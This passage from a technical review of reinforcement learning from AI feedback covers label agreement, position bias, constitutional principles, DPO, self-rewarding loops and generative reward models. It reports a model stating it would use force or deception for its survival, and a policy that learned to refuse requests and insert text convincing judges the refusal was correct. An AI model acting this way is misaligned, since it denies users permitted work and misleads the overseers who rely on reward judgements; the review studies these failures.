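Lee and colleagues measured label agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each of their three tasks. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human choice 78.0 percent of the time, PaLM 2 Small 73.8 percent and PaLM 2 Extra-Small 62.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the raters who labelled these summaries agreed with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time, so the largest model did about as well as another rater. But Lee and colleagues tested it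 only on pairs where the human rater was very confident. If the estimate for people also covers pairs where raters were less confident, the comparison favours the model.

The prompt mattered much less than the size of the model. Lee and colleagues tried a short instruction, which essentially asked which answer was better, and a detailed one like the guidelines that human raters receive. They added written reasoning, worked examples or both. Some of the results for PaLM 2 Large were:

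| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Reasoning added a little over one point on every task when used with the short instruction, and almost nothing when used with the detailed one. Most of these differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance, especially since the researchers picked the best of about ten prompts using the same pairs.

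Adding examples to the prompt helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. To check whether a poor choice of examples was to blame, Lee and colleagues drew a single example at random ten times, and the best draw only equalled the prompt without one. They suggest that the model already understood the task and that the examples distracted it. Harmlessness may differ because the model had to pick the more *harmful* answer, and an example makes this reversed question harder to misread.

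Examples can still be useful. Tamber and colleagues improved their privacy judge with human annotations about the same scenario as the message being judged, whereas Lee and colleagues showed the same examples with every pair.

#### Averaging several arguments

Averaging over several arguments had helped slightly on the 438 comparisons, but it lowered agreement when Lee and colleagues tried it on summaries. Agreement was 78.0 percent with one argument, written by always taking the most likely next token. With 16 arguments, it ranged from 76.2 percent at a sampling temperature of 0.3 to 72.8 percent at 1.0.

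The temperature is a more likely cause of the lower agreement than the averaging. Sampling is necessary to get different arguments, but it also produces worse ones. One argument sampled at temperature 1.0 misattributed a detail from one summary to the other. The number of arguments hardly mattered, since using 4 instead of 16 changed agreement by no more than 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues do not report the agreement of a single argument at those temperatures, so we can't tell whether averaging recovered some of the loss.

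### The order of the answers

Because the models judged every pair of summaries in both orders, Lee and colleagues could also measure how often position decided the choice. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary each time, in 18 percent of pairs, compared with 21 percent for Small and 56 percent for Extra-Small. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the summary shown first, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

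The remedy is to average the results from the two orders. Suppose the model sees summary A first and gives it a probability of 0.8. When B comes first, the model gives B 0.6 and A 0.4. It prefers whichever summary comes first, but A's average is 0.6, so the label favours A.

This works whenever the bias is a constant push towards one position. Let $c$ be the log-odds that the model would give A if position had no effect, and let $b$ be the push towards the first position. The averaged label for A is

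$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(c+b) + \sigma(c-b)\big]$$

Since $\sigma(c-b) = 1 - \sigma(b-c)$, the average is above one half exactly when $c + b > b - c$, that is, when $c > 0$. The label therefore favours the answer that the model rates higher on content, however large $b$ is.

A strong bias still weakens the label. With $c = 1$ and no bias, A would get 0.73. With $b = 4$, the two readings are 0.99 and 0.05, which average 0.52, so the preference model learns a score gap of 0.08 instead of 1.0. Hard labels would lose the pair altogether, because the two verdicts contradict each other.

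Position bias might explain much of the difference between large and small feedback models. If averaged labels are no better than chance on the pairs where a model chose the same position in both orders, Extra-Small's overall agreement of 62.7 percent implies 79 percent on the remaining pairs, compared with 80 percent for Small and 84 percent for Large. The remaining pairs are probably easier, particularly for the smallest model, so Extra-Small probably judges content less well than these figures suggest.

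A preference model is also fairly well protected from position bias. It scores one answer at a time, so if the developer shuffles the answers, it cannot learn to favour a position. The bias then acts as random error, which shrinks the score gaps without reversing them. Consistent with this, the preference model trained on Extra-Small's labels matched human choices 66.4 percent of the time, more often than the labels themselves did. However, the preference model trained on Large's labels matched human choices 74.2 percent of the time, less often than the labels, which matched 78.0 percent. The labels and the preference models were tested on different pairs, so these comparisons are only rough.

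### When better labels give a better policy

The two labelling prompts that Lee and colleagues compared by training a summarisation policy with each also differed in label agreement, so the experiment tests whether agreement matters for the final policy:

| Measure | Short instruction | Detailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Preference model's accuracy on human choices | 77.9% | 74.2% |
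| Policy's win rate over the baseline | 63% | 67% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 63% |

The second policy won 59 percent of the direct comparisons, or 55 percent after correcting for length. The better labels produced the better policy, even though the preference model trained on them looked worse.

The accuracy figure measures only which answer gets the higher score, but training the policy also depends on how far apart the scores are. Written reasoning makes labels more extreme, which would widen the gaps between the second preference model's scores. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the training objective as halving the KL penalty, so the second policy may have done better partly because it could move further from its starting point. Rescaling both models' scores to the same spread before reinforcement learning would test this explanation, but Lee and colleagues did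 not do this.

The difference could also be due to chance. The main experiment used the same detailed prompt with reasoning, and there the policy beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent here. That 4-point change between evaluations is as large as the difference between the two policies in the table. The direct comparison is statistically significant, but this accounts only for variation between the evaluators' judgements, not for variation between training runs.

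The smallest feedback model's labels agreed with people 15 percentage points less often than the largest model's, yet they produced nearly as good a policy. This is further evidence against a close link between label agreement and policy quality. Label agreement is useful for rejecting a feedback model that barely beats chance, but a two-point difference between prompts is little help in predicting which will produce the better policy.

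### One broad principle or many specific ones

Agreement with past raters is also the wrong test when a developer wants something the raters never considered. Anthropic had this problem with statements about power and self-preservation. One of its models, trained with RLHF for helpfulness, wrote that it would be willing to use force or deception to protect something essential to its survival. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether principles could discourage such statements, and how specific the principles had to be.

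The researchers chose five traits: a stated desire for power, self-preservation, self-replication or a self-identity, and a tendency to seek risk. For each trait, they wrote four principles and had a language model generate questions that might bring the trait out. A 6.4-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each question, and a pretrained 175-billion-parameter model compared them using one of that trait's principles, chosen at random. The researchers then trained a 175-billion-parameter preference model on the resulting soft labels.

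The same feedback model then judged the same pairs under nine variations of a principle that mentions only the good of humanity. Under one of them, the model chooses the response that "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer. Only the principles differed, so the comparison isolates their effect unusually well.

The test had nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless and a risky answer. The preference model with specific principles did slightly better on average than the one with broad principles. The broad-principles model came close on several traits and did worst on self-identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60 percent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the good of humanity has little obvious bearing on whether an AI claims an identity.

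On ordinary harms, the broad principles instead gave a more accurate preference model than the specific ones, as measured on 500 questions on which four crowdworkers had all agreed. The broad-principle model was also more accurate than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, even though its own training questions concerned traits such as power-seeking. Broad principles seem to generalise better to behaviour that nobody listed, while specific ones seem to work best on the behaviour they name.

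However, broad principles need a large model. Smaller preference models trained on the same labels, with up to 52 billion parameters, were poor at detecting most of the traits, and performance jumped at 175 billion. Performance also jumped with the specific principles, but small models could already detect some of the simpler traits. Detecting ordinary harm did not require such a large model.

Kundu and colleagues also trained a policy with the broad principles and human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated it almost as helpful and harmless as a policy trained with principles aimed at ordinary harms, and it expressed much less desire for power. The number of principles seems to matter little in the supervised stage of Constitutional AI too. Bai and colleagues varied the number used to rewrite answers and saw no significant effect on harmlessness scores, though they expected a larger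 set to produce more varied answers.

A short constitution has the drawback of leaving more for the feedback model to fill in. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this may favour the perspectives best represented in the training data, and that a developer may struggle to notice this effect before deployment.

### One preference model per principle

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each of about a dozen narrow principles, such as factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness, rather than one model that scored them all together. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged every pair of answers once per principle and was instructed to consider only that principle. During reinforcement learning, a formula combined the scores into one reward.

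The formula determines which answer the policy learns to prefer when principles conflict. Suppose one answer scores 2, 2 and −3 on three principles and another scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.33 and 0.2, so a policy trained on the average learns to prefer the first answer. If the reward is the lowest of the three scores, the policy learns to prefer the second. A developer can therefore give one principle something like a veto, which is impossible if the labels are averaged.

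Williams tested the combined scores on Anthropic's human comparisons. Every formula beat a single preference model trained in the style of Constitutional AI, and all of them did about equally well. A weighted sum had an advantage over the single model because Williams fitted its weights to human preferences. The fitted weights cannot explain the whole gain, though, since the median and the minimum don't use them and did about as well.

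Using separate preference models also improved the policies. Crowdworkers compared two versions of Llama-2-7B over more than 4,000 turns of conversation and preferred the one trained against separate preference models by a large margin. When the separate models were built on GPT-2-medium, which has about a twentieth as many parameters, the resulting Llama policy did as well as the one trained against a single Llama preference model.

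When GPT-4-Turbo judged policies of several sizes, the method's advantage was smaller for larger models. Williams concludes that the method may help less for frontier models. One possible reason is that a larger preference model can represent many principles in a single score well enough that scoring them separately adds little. The method also needs about a dozen times as many verdicts for each pair.

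Using a separate model for each principle makes the human data easier to inspect. Sycophancy was the only principle to receive a negative weight, which indicates that Anthropic's raters tended to choose the more sycophantic answer. A developer can set that weight to zero without collecting new labels. Doing so slightly lowered agreement with the raters, which may be the better outcome in this case.

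### Pairs built to differ

The quality of the preference model depends on the pairs of answers as well as the judgements. Kundu and colleagues generated answers with models of three sizes, keeping the questions, principles and feedback model the same. The preference model trained on answers from the smallest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, consistently beat those trained on answers from the models with 22 billion and 175 billion. The smallest model's answers were probably more varied, which gives the feedback model clearer differences to judge.

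Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), which Yang, Klein and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses contrasting prompts to make two answers differ, so no model has to judge them. The same model answers each question under both prompts, for example one that calls for a harmless answer and one that calls for a harmful answer. The answer to the first prompt is automatically labelled as the preferred one. The preference model then trains on these pairs with the two prompts removed, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

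This method suits small models, which may follow an instruction to be harmless more reliably than they can judge harmlessness, and it avoids position bias entirely. But the label is wrong whenever the second prompt produces the better answer. The preference model may also learn incidental differences between the two kinds of answer, such as a stock phrase that the harmless prompt produces.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested a related method, RMBoost, in which a strong model edits its own answer to make it better or worse. Compared with ordinary labels, RMBoost raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.8 to 75.2 percent with Qwen3-14B as the strong model, but lowered it from 70.3 to 67.3 percent with GPT-4o.

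### Asking for more than a choice

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with several others, including RMBoost. They argue that a strong language model can supply much more than a judgement of which answer is better. Their student was a 3-billion-parameter preference model built on Qwen2.5, and the teacher was either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B. They took 10,000 instructions from a public dataset and had four open models write the answers. As a baseline, they trained the student on hard labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

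The first addition is a measure of how much better the winner is. The teacher scores both answers from 1 to 10, and the student's loss is the squared difference between its own score gap and the teacher's. If the teacher gives 8 and 5, the loss is zero when the student's gap is also 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 means a 95 percent probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, so the loss implicitly treats one point on the teacher's scale as one unit of log-odds.

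Next, the teacher explains what is wrong with the losing answer and fixes it with as few changes as possible. In one example, the losing answer tells a Python user to get the last element of a list with `L[0]`, and the revision changes only the index, to `L[-1]`. The two answers have the same length and style, so the student can learn only from the correction. The teacher also scores the revision, given the original's score and its own criticism. Without this context, it often gave such similar answers the same score.

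Finally, the student keeps its ability to generate text. Alongside the scoring task, it learns to predict the teacher's own answers, which is meant to stop it from losing its general knowledge of language. The table shows accuracy as Zhou and colleagues added each part:

| Training | RewardBench, GPT-4o | RM-Bench, GPT-4o | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 70.3% | 55.9% | 71.8% | 56.7% |
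| + score gaps | 72.7% | 57.3% | 75.7% | 59.5% |
| + rewritten answers | 76.8% | 58.8% | 78.7% | 61.5% |
| + text prediction | 79.5% | 61.1% | 80.2% | 62.7% |

The rewritten answers did the most to reduce the student's reliance on style. RM-Bench includes a hard portion in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the student trained on hard labels got 13.6 percent of these right, far below chance. Using score gaps raised this to 19.0 percent, and using rewritten answers raised it to 34.6 percent. GPT-4o scored 48.2 percent as a judge, so the student trained on hard labels was much more biased toward style than its teacher. When answers come from different models, style and quality tend to vary together, and style may be easier than quality for a small preference model to learn.

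The gain from rewriting can't be attributed to better labels alone, though, because Zhou and colleagues added the rewritten pairs to the original ones, which also gave the student more data. An equal number of extra pairs with ordinary labels would have been a useful control.

The policies improved by less than the preference models did. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with three reinforcement learning algorithms and two sets of prompts, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. The policy won 9 percent of comparisons before reinforcement learning, and 14 to 18 percent after reinforcement learning with a preference model trained on ordinary GPT-4o labels. The full method added 1.9 to 2.7 points to that. Switching from PPO to a newer algorithm, GRPO, added 3 to 4 points with either kind of preference model.

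GPT-4o was also the judge in that test, and it may have favoured policies that had learned more of its preferences. People judged the policies in only one experiment, on customer service for an online shop. Five experts rated answers to 1,000 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The untrained policy averaged 3.1, the policy trained with ordinary labels 3.4 and the policy trained with the full method 3.5.

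## Experiments that remove or repeat the preference-model step

RLHF needs a preference model during reinforcement learning because people cannot score every answer the policy writes. A feedback model can score them all, so a developer could use its scores as the reward. The developer could also train the policy on the labelled pairs without any reward, or let the policy judge its own answers. Experiments with these alternatives help show what the separate preference model contributes.

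### Using the feedback model's score as the reward

Lee and colleagues tested direct scoring on summaries and helpful dialogue. For summaries, the prompt tells the feedback model that it is an expert rater and asks for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The Reddit post and the policy's summary follow. The researchers take the probabilities that the model gives to the ten possible scores, rescale them to sum to one, and compute the mean

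$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability of score $i$. They then rescale the mean to lie between −1 and 1 and use the result as the reward.

Suppose the feedback model gives a summary a 20 percent chance of scoring 6, a 50 percent chance of 7 and a 30 percent chance of 8. The mean is 7.1, which a linear rescaling turns into $(7.1 - 5.5)/4.5 = 0.36$. A second summary with the probabilities of 6 and 8 swapped has a mean of 6.9 and a reward of 0.31. A reward based only on the most likely score would be the same for both, since that score is 7 in each case. The difference of 0.04 is small, but Lee and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.05, against 0.95 for the reward. At those weights, the difference offsets the penalty for making the better summary about 2.3 times as likely as under the starting model.

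To measure what the preference model adds or loses, they trained two summarisation policies with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the feedback model. For one policy, it scored every summary during training. For the other, it labelled pairs in advance and a preference model learned from the labels. Human evaluators preferred direct scoring:

| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring over the baseline | 74% | 65% |
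| Preference model over the baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring over the preference model | 60% | 56% |

The policy for helpful dialogue beat its starting checkpoint 66 percent of the time, but there was no comparison policy trained with a preference model and the same feedback model.

### Why direct scoring did better

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons: the preference model is an imperfect copy of the feedback model, and it becomes stale as the policy changes, whereas the feedback model judges each new summary directly. In this experiment, the preference model was at a disadvantage from the start because it had been trained on summaries written by OpenAI's models.

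But the two arms also used different kinds of label. Extra-Small's strong position bias probably left many of its pairwise labels close to even, whereas scoring a single summary involves no order. The pairwise labels also came from a detailed prompt with written reasoning, while the scores came from a short prompt without reasoning. The scale of the reward differed too. Near-even labels produce small gaps in reward, so the policy trained with them may have moved less.

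Position bias is probably not the main cause. PaLM 2 Large had much less of it than Extra-Small, but after the length correction, the policy trained using Large's labels was no better than the one trained using Extra-Small's. The comparison is rough, because the result for Large's labels varied by 4 percentage points between two evaluations. Lee and colleagues did not train a preference model on the 1-to-10 scores, which would separate the effect of the label format from the effect of distillation, or retrain it on the policy's latest summaries, which would isolate the effect of staleness.

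Later work shows that a stale preference model can limit a policy's improvement. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reweights the original comparisons towards answers that the current policy is likely to give, then retrains the preference model on them. The policy kept improving without new labels, while standard training stagnated. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), adapting the preference model to the policy's latest answers during training also made the policy learn faster and generalise better.

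The evidence on label format is mixed. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that asking a feedback model only to choose between two answers limits what it can contribute, and reports that AI scores consistently agreed with human preferences better than AI choices did. But *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which 1-to-10 scores worked poorly as a reward when the judge had no reference answer. Direct scoring may therefore suit short summaries better than answers that are hard to check.

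### Training on the pairs themselves

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward during training. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. The loss for training a preference model then becomes a loss for training the policy:

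$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy is in effect its own preference model. Its implied score for an answer depends on how much more likely it is to give that answer than when training began.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The implied score gap is $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.14$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. A gap of 1.0, which corresponds to a 73 percent preference, requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of about 22,000.

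The loss is just as low if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected answer becomes an eighth as likely. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that both probabilities often fall. Its explanation is that the push against the rejected answer grows much stronger than the push towards the preferred one, and since the two answers usually share many tokens, the preferred answer becomes less likely too.

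The procedure is the same with AI labels, except that a feedback model picks the preferred answer. The chat model Zephyr was an early example. According to *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), several language models answered each prompt, a stronger model such as GPT-4 rated the answers, and Zephyr was trained with DPO on the resulting preferences.

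Training this way can take very little data and compute. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 89 pairs, keeping only those on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. Training took four and a half minutes of GPU time. On 24 held-out items, the new model won 18 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4, mostly because it had stopped repeating itself. A test this small can detect such an obvious fault, but it provides little evidence about subtler preferences.

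#### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

DPO does not use a preference model, but its preference pairs become outdated just as a preference model does. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO gives the policy no signal to move towards a high-quality answer that is missing from the pairs. A preference model can score such an answer if the policy generates it, although the score may be wrong.

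A feedback model can label new pairs throughout training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current policy writes two answers, a language model picks the better one, and DPO updates the policy. The clinical-notes paper cites research in which online systems of this kind did significantly better than DPO on fixed pairs. This favours fresh labels, but it does not show whether a preference model is useful. Testing that would require two policies trained on the same AI labels, one with DPO and one through a preference model.

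### Policies that label their own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training loop in which the current policy also does the labelling. The policy writes several answers to each prompt and scores them, and the scores determine the preferred and rejected answers. DPO then trains the next version of the policy, which repeats the process. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF*, the model improved both at following instructions and at judging answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) added a step in which the model judges its own judgements, to train its skill as a judge too.

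A loop like this has no fixed standard, because an error in one round changes the model that labels the next. If the model favours long answers, for example, training makes the policy write longer ones, and the new policy may favour length even more. In ordinary RLAIF, the feedback model is frozen, so any errors it makes are consistent throughout training.

Repeated training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the judge. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-corrected win rate of ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 28.7 percent in the second round and fell to 23.4 percent in the third. Using an average of earlier policies as the reference model raised the third-round figure to 31.6 percent, and using an adaptively weighted average raised it to 38.8 percent. The choice of reference model seems to explain much of the decline, so a falling score in a self-judging loop does not prove that the labels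 have become worse.

The clearest examples of collapse come from an even simpler reward, a model's agreement with itself. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and rewarded answers that matched the model's other samples. The model mostly settled on the same letter for every question, which earns the full reward whatever the question. A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented this, but in some runs a bonus that kept a varied model from collapsing was too weak to reverse a collapse that had already happened.

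Fu and colleagues proved that a more favourable outcome is also possible, in which further rounds overcome a poor start. Both outcomes are possible because a model can agree with itself without judging quality. A feedback model with written principles does judge quality, so the letter experiment is an extreme case of what can happen in self-judging loops.

### Self-grading with rubrics

A rubric is a list of specific criteria for one task, each worth a number of points. It gives a self-judging policy an outside standard. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics that physicians helped create. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 conversations and tested it on the 1,000 hardest.

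The policy writes four answers to each prompt and checks each answer against every criterion separately. Some criteria have negative points. If a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3, 2 and −4 points, an answer that meets all but the 2-point criterion gets a reward of $(5 + 3 - 4)/10 = 0.4$. The version of the policy that wrote the answers also grades them, so the grader changes as training proceeds.

GPT-4.1 graded the final answers:

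| Model | Score on the hard questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen Qwen3-32B as grader | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as grader | 0.486 and 0.500 |

The two self-grading scores come from runs that used different sampling temperatures for the grader. Ye and colleagues found that temperature barely affected grading accuracy, so the difference between the runs may be mostly chance. Self-grading's advantage over the frozen grader is about three times as large as that difference, but still small compared with the gain from either kind of training.

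The policy's agreement with physicians' verdicts did not decline during training, and it moved together with the length of the policy's answers. The policy was a lenient judge, however, and before training Qwen3-32B scored its own answers at 0.288, almost twice GPT-4.1's score for them. This leniency does no harm if it adds the same bonus to all four answers to a prompt, because the algorithm compares each answer's reward with their average.

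Training was less stable with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and crashed after roughly 600 steps because the model began to repeat itself. Adding 1,000 of GPT-4.1's gradings to the training data raised the 8B model's score from 0.354 to 0.380, as graded by Qwen3-32B, but made the 32B model worse.

These results are good evidence that a policy can apply a detailed standard to its own work, but weaker evidence that it can produce that standard itself. Much of the medical judgement came from the physicians' rubrics, just as much of the privacy judgement came from human annotations when Tamber and colleagues had a policy judge its own privacy decisions. Training on synthetic prompts and rubrics also helped, but less. The test also rewards thoroughness, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The trained policy wrote much longer answers, which scored higher for completeness but lower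 for clear communication.

Ye and colleagues also tried plain imitation, which Sharma and colleagues recommend as a baseline. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's ideal answers lowered the score, as graded by another model, from 0.199 to almost zero. This may be because the ideal answers contained no reasoning for the model to learn from.

### Reward models that write before they decide

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer or choosing between answers, whereas an ordinary preference model gives only a score. Developers train it specifically to judge, unlike the feedback model in Constitutional AI.

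*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method for training an LLM judge. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes its reasoning and names a winner. It receives a reward of 1 if the winner matches a known preference label and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded judgements more likely. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, good and bad steps in the reasoning receive the same credit.

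The labels can come from people, language models or both. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters chose the better of two stories for over 4,000 pairs without giving reasons, which Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote. Li and colleagues kept about 1,400 pairs on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriter whichever story came first, and fine-tuned their judge on those. For reinforcement learning, they combined the remaining human labels with new pairs on which several language models all agreed. The judge matched the screenwriters on 68 percent of test pairs.

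Requiring unanimity removes many random errors but leaves the errors that all the models share. It also favours pairs with an obvious winner. The human labels, by contrast, stayed in the training data even when they differed from Gemini's judgements, so they could correct its mistakes.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, started from 109,000 pairs in four public datasets and treated the existing labels as correct. They had a much larger language model write a structured evaluation of each pair, and discarded any evaluation that disagreed with the label. Their judge lists the differences between two answers, separates the important ones from the superficial ones, derives criteria from the important ones, and then decides.

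Their results do not show that writing out reasons is always better. Their 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 81.1 percent across RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 79.1 percent for the best ordinary preference model they tested. But that preference model beat all seven of the other generative models, which averaged between 72.2 and 78.3 percent. It also scored higher than the new judge on RewardBench (90.4 against 86.1 percent), though lower on RM-Bench (67.7 against 76.1 percent). Explicit comparison therefore seems to help most when an attractive style could mislead the judge. They did not test the Skywork-Reward-V2 preference models.

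### Overoptimisation without a preference model

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against a judge for a long time, which accuracy on fixed pairs does not show. They used a version of Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment, with the open model gpt-oss-120b in place of human raters. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, then used these models as judges during reinforcement learning. The reward was the probability-weighted mean score, as in direct scoring.

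Judges that gave a score without reasoning led to severe overoptimisation. Most policies eventually received close to the maximum score from their own judge while their score from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened with judges from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and with three different starting policies. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline either. Replacing a Bradley-Terry preference model with a language model that gives scores therefore does not by itself prevent overoptimisation.

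At first, judges that reasoned appeared to solve the problem, because the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. But Liu and colleagues read a Llama 3.1 8B policy's answers and found that it had learned to refuse requests and add text designed to convince the judge that the refusal was correct. It did so in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. Changing the judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it.

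The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard. This policy scored 89.6 percent there, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 was also the final grader in the HealthBench experiment. Nothing suggests that Ye and colleagues' policy used a similar trick, but a high score from one language model does not rule it out.

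Agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict which judges led to the falling scores. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.86 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 0.88, or 0.90 when gpt-oss-120b wrote it a rubric for each prompt, yet policies trained against it lost their gains. Another 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned but had never learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, scored 0.85, and policies trained against it also failed.

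One possible explanation is that a judge trained on another model's reasoning also learns that model's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the judge can also fool the model. On this view, the reasoning judges imitated gpt-oss-120b more closely but were not much harder to exploit. The other judges had different weaknesses, so the tricks their policies learned did not work on gpt-oss-120b, which made the overoptimisation visible. Because gpt-oss-120b was the gold standard, fooling it counted as improvement. Human evaluation of the policies at several stages of training would have separated real improvement from deception.

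### Cost and inspection

A preference model's clearest advantage is that it reduces computation during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues point out that using a very large feedback model can be practical when it labels each pair only once. For their summaries, labelling 92,000 pairs in both orders took about 184,000 judgements. Direct scoring needs a judgement for every summary the policy writes during training. That meant over 900,000 judgements for eight passes over some 117,000 posts, if the policy wrote one summary per post on each pass. They used their smallest model for direct scoring to reduce the computation.

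Reasoning greatly increases the compute needed for each judgement. Liu and colleagues' strongest judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score, and they needed as many GPUs to run the reasoning judges as to train the policy. Judging answers in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them individually, because the judge compares each answer with every other answer in its group. Low-effort reasoning used only 43 tokens per judgement but led to worse overoptimisation.

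Self-grading requires no extra hardware to run a separate judge. Ye and colleagues used 32 GPUs instead of 64, and each training step was 25 to 35 percent faster, so a step used a little over a third as much GPU time. They warn that these savings depend on the training implementation.

| Method | Judging work during training | Staleness | What a developer can inspect | Evidence on overoptimisation |
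|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model on AI labels | One quick score per answer | Grows unless the developer retrains the model | The labels and the scores | Observed repeatedly |
| Direct scoring | One call to the feedback model per answer | No preference model to become stale | The prompt and the score probabilities | Severe with judges trained to score without reasoning |
| DPO on fixed AI pairs | None | The pairs become outdated | The pairs and their labels | Both answers' probabilities can fall |
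| Self-grading with rubrics | The policy checks every criterion | The grader changes with the policy | A verdict on each criterion | Gains held up under another grader for the 32B model, but training of the 8B model crashed |
| Generative reward model | Often hundreds of tokens per judgement | Possible, since its training pairs are fixed | The written reasoning | A policy learned to fool the judge and stronger models |

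Written reasoning is easier to inspect than a bare score, but it may not show why the judge chose an answer. Chen and colleagues warn that a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can learn to rely on length or formatting and then invent plausible criteria to justify its choice. They therefore reward the judge only when its verdict is right, with the reward proportional to how well the differences and criteria it lists match verified evidence. For each pair of answers, they count no more claims than there are pieces of evidence, so the judge cannot earn extra reward by listing everything it can think of.

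## Tests for biases and inherited traits in the labels

A preference model learns to reward traits that are more common in the preferred answers, whether people or a feedback model chose those answers. Researchers have looked for biases in the labels, in the preference model's scores and in the trained policy's answers. A bias may grow or shrink from one stage to the next, so it matters which stage each study measured.

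### Agreement with the user in human labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined the helpfulness labels from Anthropic's first RLHF project. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices on held-out pairs, roughly matching a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

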